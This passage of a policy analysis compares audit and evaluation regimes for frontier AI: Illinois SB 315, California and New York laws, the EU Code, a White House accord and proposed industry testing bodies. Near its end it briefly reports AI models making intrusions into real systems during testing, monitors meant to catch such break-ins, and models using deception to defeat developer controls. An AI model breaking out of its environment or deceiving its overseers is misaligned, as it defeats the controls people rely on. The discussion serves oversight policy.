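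The law does not define "financial interest". Owning shares presumably counts, but it is less clear whether Accenture's joint investment with Anthropic would give either firm a financial interest in the other.

SB 315 also does not stop auditors from checking a framework they helped write or auditing a company where they used to work. The audit report must name everyone involved and disclose their conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign it. If friendships count as conflicts, this would improve on METR's general disclosure of social ties, because readers would learn whether the people with those ties had worked on the audit.

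The auditor is entitled to unredacted versions of everything the company publishes under the law. But the company can require the auditor to read documents on company premises and can restrict copying and note-taking, so the auditor could read all twenty of Model M's test runs and still struggle to compare them. The law refers to "materials" and does not expressly give the auditor a right to interview staff or test the model.

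Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency management agency and attorney general. It may redact whatever it needs to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but must describe and justify the redactions as far as secrecy allows. The officials can ask for access to the report, but the company may redact that version too. Another clause exempts any unredacted copy the officials hold from freedom-of-information requests, so the legislature evidently thought they might obtain one, though it did not give them a clear right to it.

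An auditor who finds material deviations from the law must explain them in the report and recommend any improvements. The company has no explicit duty to adopt the recommendations or to stop using a model. If a company breaks its own framework, the attorney general can sue it for up to $1 million for the first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Even the smallest company the law covers takes in $1 million in less than eighteen hours. Nobody else can sue under the act, so publication may put more pressure on companies than the fines do, because customers, investors and insurers can read about the deviations.

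### California and New York

SB 315 largely follows the earlier California and New York laws, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). All three require developers to publish a framework, issue transparency reports about their models and report serious incidents. The largest difference is that SB 315 also requires an audit. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) confirms that neither California nor New York requires one.

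Large developers in those states must describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and to judge whether their protections work. They must also disclose the extent to which outside evaluators took part in assessing a new model. A company that used no outside evaluators could probably comply by saying so. The disclosure requirement puts some pressure on companies that do not want to look worse than their competitors, but readers learn only that outsiders were involved, which could mean anything from an afternoon of testing to METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic.

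Akerman, another law firm, notes that neither state has a clear mechanism yet for verifying that a developer follows its own framework. The attorney general can act on a breach only after someone notices it, and that person will often be an employee. California lets covered employees sue over retaliation, as Wilson Sonsini explains, whereas New York's act has no whistleblower provisions. Illinois requires an anonymous internal reporting channel, monthly updates for whoever used it, and quarterly summaries for officers and directors.

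These protections do not cover every employee. In Illinois, a "covered employee" is someone responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. That would include a safety tester, but it might not include an engineer in the research department who happened to notice that the test software stopped after six hours. An engineer who was not covered would have to rely on the state's general whistleblower law.

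### The EU's external evaluators

Of these instruments, only the EU Code requires outsiders to test the AI model itself. Besides running its own tests, a company that signs must have qualified independent evaluators test the model for systemic risks. The Code's internal division of responsibilities resembles the three lines model.

The first exception applies when a model is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already had a full risk assessment. The second applies when a company searches early, for example with a public call open for 20 business days, but cannot find a qualified evaluator. The company must then allow for the extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

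To qualify, evaluators need expertise in the risk, experience testing models, and good information security, and they must agree to protect confidential information. The company must give them adequate access, information and time. It may not store or analyse their prompts or the model's answers without their permission, which makes it harder for the company to learn the questions and train its next model to pass.

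Both exceptions give the company a lot of discretion. Outsiders would often want to test the very claim that a new model is as safe as the last one. A company could also fail to find an evaluator because it offered two weeks, a low fee and a severe confidentiality agreement. The Code requires the company, in its report to the AI Office, to justify its use of an exception, and the Office can ask to see the terms of the search. If the Office accepts weak explanations, companies will have little reason to search hard for an evaluator.

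The Code is voluntary, but the AI Act it supports is binding. The European Commission can fine a developer of general-purpose models that breaches the Act up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A large company could therefore be fined far more in Europe than in Illinois, though a bad evaluation is not in itself a breach.

### Following a policy and having a claim tested

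According to the law firm Cooley (2026), regulators under SB 315 are moving from asking companies to describe their risk processes to asking them to demonstrate that these processes work as intended. This improves on self-reporting, but a process can work as the company intended and still produce a false claim.

The company behind Model M could pass an Illinois audit despite the six-hour cut-off, because its staff followed the rule on test projects. An evaluator under the EU Code who designs new projects is more likely to find the problem, because their task is to find out what the model can do.

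An Illinois auditor could still have to check the claim itself, because the audit covers compliance with the whole section of the act that contains the framework duty, and that section also forbids "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk". To check compliance with this ban, the auditor has to ask whether the company's published safety claims are true. The company has a defence if it made a statement in good faith and the statement was reasonable in the circumstances, but whether it was reasonable depends on the evidence. A diligent auditor would read the test runs, though one working for a low fee might accept a letter from the company's lawyers instead.

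The act is somewhat unclear about which kind of audit it requires. Illinois may accept compliance with a federal law in place of its own, but only if the federal law requires independent audits of a developer's "assessment of catastrophic risks". Read literally, this would require auditors to check the assessment itself, not just whether the developer carried one out.

The auditor must also assess the company's internal controls, including whether it has designated and empowered senior staff to implement them. As part of this assessment, the auditor could ask who owns each safety claim and whether that person has ever been able to delay a launch. An auditor who found no owner would have good reason to examine the evidence more closely, though the answers would not establish that a claim is true.

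Laws that punish a company for breaking its own policy favor vague policies, which are hard to break. If Model M's framework promised "appropriate testing", twelve projects would comply as well as twenty. SB 315 limits this by listing ten topics that a framework must cover, including thresholds, the use of third parties and the risks of using models inside the company. A company that makes a material change to its framework must also publish the new text and a justification within 30 days, but it can still cut the number of projects to twelve if it explains why.

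### The White House accord

President Trump published the two-page accord on 29 September 2026. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed it, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*, record. Its commitments come in four layers, which Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, during training and in use.
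2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls are working.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the internal teams and receives reports from them and from the auditors.

On paper, this is closer to testing a claim than the Illinois audit is. Model M's twenty test projects are a control of the first kind, so an auditor who asked whether they worked would have to consider the six-hour limit. The board committee is also supposed to make sure the company fixes the problems the auditor finds, while SB 315 provides only for recommendations.

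However, the accord creates no new legal duties. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." Duball, in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, reports that Trump called the accord "morally binding" and that the administration announced no way to enforce it. Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse of AI, but not the Federal Trade Commission, which pursues companies that deceive consumers.

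The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force in December, a meeting also covered in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. The White House then posted a statement on X on 3 December with dates for each company. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists these dates, with SpaceX in place of xAI.

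- **By 31 December 2026:** form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls.
- **By 31 January 2027:** have minimum internal standards for those controls in place, and aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The auditor starts a month before the standards are in place. During that month, an experienced auditor can warn the company if a draft standard is too vague to check. But the company's own staff should write the standard, or the auditor will be reviewing their own work later in the year.

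The accord sets no deadline for the auditor to finish, so a company could hire a firm in December and have no results a year later. As Mascellino and Stan report them, the commitments also don't specify how much the auditor may see, whether anyone outside the company will read the findings, or what ties to the company would disqualify an auditor. Because the accord allows an "evaluator", Anthropic could perhaps cite the METR team already working in its offices. But METR has so far reviewed particular reports and questions, and it may not want to be responsible for auditing the company's controls.

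Commercial auditors have noticed the gap. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, sees a "giant loophole" in the accord. Another auditor argues in Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) that a credible market would protect auditors who do the work properly from being undercut by those who don't. Desai's firm sells the kind of AI assurance the article discusses, and established firms often welcome rules that keep out cheaper rivals. The argument is still sound, because a firm that intends to read the test runs before issuing a certificate will have to charge more than one that doesn't, and the accord gives a company no reason to pay the difference.

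State law may unintentionally make the pledge partly enforceable. SB 315 bars developers from making materially false or misleading statements about how they manage catastrophic risk. The Illinois attorney general might have a case against a covered company that announced an independent auditor had found its controls effective when the auditor had only read a list of them.

### A self-regulator for AI

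In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed an American-led standards body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private, non-profit organisation that writes rules for American brokers, inspects them, and can fine them or expel them from the business. A government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), supervises it. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that by September, leaders from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI were discussing a body that would test advanced models before deployment.

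Hassabis wants testing that is "dynamic, adaptable, and rigorous". An industry body could revise its tests in weeks, whereas the audits required by a law Illinois passed in 2026 don't begin until 2028. The body could afford to hire people whom AI companies would otherwise employ. It could also run the same secret tests on every member's models, which would make the results comparable, unlike those of METR's separate reviews. If the body assigned the testers, no company could choose a lenient one.

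One objection is that the members would pay for the body. Each member would have less power over it than a client has over its auditor, because if one of the six equal contributors left, the body would lose only a sixth of its income. But all six would prefer tests that their models pass, and together they would control the entire budget. They might also design requirements that they can easily meet but a new competitor cannot.

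FINRA also depends on fees from the firms it regulates. Its members are less able to use those fees as a threat, because brokers who deal with the public generally have to belong and the SEC has to approve FINRA's rules. SB 315 applies the same principle on a smaller scale by requiring each large developer to pay its share of the state's cost of administering the act. A developer cannot withhold the money because it dislikes an investigation. The objection is therefore strong against a voluntary body but weaker against one with compulsory membership and fees and a public supervisor. Congress would have to create a compulsory body, and Duball describes Congress as deadlocked over AI legislation that Trump opposes.

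A testing body would also need more than independence from its members. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, an advocacy group, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". Bogen's list includes measurement standards, a way to tell affected outsiders about failed checks, a duty to fix deficiencies, and a clear allocation of responsibilities. FINRA can expel a broker that ignores its findings. A testing body that could only publish a score would have no comparable power, though a bad score might frighten a company's customers.

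Elon Musk has suggested that the leading American and Chinese companies test one another's models before release. Rivals have the skill to find faults and a reason to look for them. They also have a reason to exaggerate those faults, or to go easy on each other if their own models will be tested too. Each company would also have to show an unreleased model to its competitors.

The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan proposal in the House of Representatives that OpenAI supports, would require leading developers to embed outside evaluators in their work. Anthropic already does this voluntarily with METR. A legal duty would matter most after a critical report, when a company might otherwise end the arrangement.

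### What makes verification workable

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a long study published by the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank, covers how California should apply SB 53. Scott Singer was the lead writer. The study describes an approach in which the state trusts companies to design their own safeguards and disclose the evidence, because they know most about their models. Government bodies then verify what the companies claim. Some of the people involved have since joined organisations with a stake in the subject: one author now works at Anthropic, another at California's Office of Emergency Services, and a member of the advisory group at OpenAI.

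SB 53's provisions for trusting developers' claims are much better developed than its provisions for checking them. Ziosi and colleagues think California needs to strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that automates AI research. They treat the law as a first step that will mainly produce evidence for later policy. On that view, the lack of an audit requirement is easier to excuse in 2026 than it would be in 2030.

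They single out the level of detail in frameworks as one of the choices that will shape the system for years. A framework has to be specific enough that two auditors with the same records would agree on whether the company had followed it. A rule such as "Twenty projects, each with at least forty hours of running time" is specific enough. But this much detail also makes bad rules harder to change quickly, which is a problem when the company learns that its projects measure the wrong thing.

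Incident reports matter for verification because they show whether protections worked outside a test. If a company claims that its monitors catch nearly all break-ins by its models, a regulator can compare the claim with what happened, but only if it hears about the break-ins. In Illinois, unauthorised access to a model's weights or loss of control of a model counts as a critical safety incident only if it results in death or injury. Deception counts if a model uses it to defeat its developer's controls and thereby shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The four intrusions into real systems that Anthropic found in its test records might well fall outside these definitions, although they were better evidence about its monitoring than most of its planned tests. A broader definition would bring in more reports, and the state would need people who could tell the serious ones from the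 rest. Ziosi and colleagues count this sorting among California's early decisions.

Outside review also requires enough reviewers. The outside review of one Google DeepMind safety case took about four person-months. If each of the six companies in the White House accord had ten safety claims of that size, reviewing them all once a year would take 240 person-months, or twenty people working full-time, which is more than half of METR's staff.
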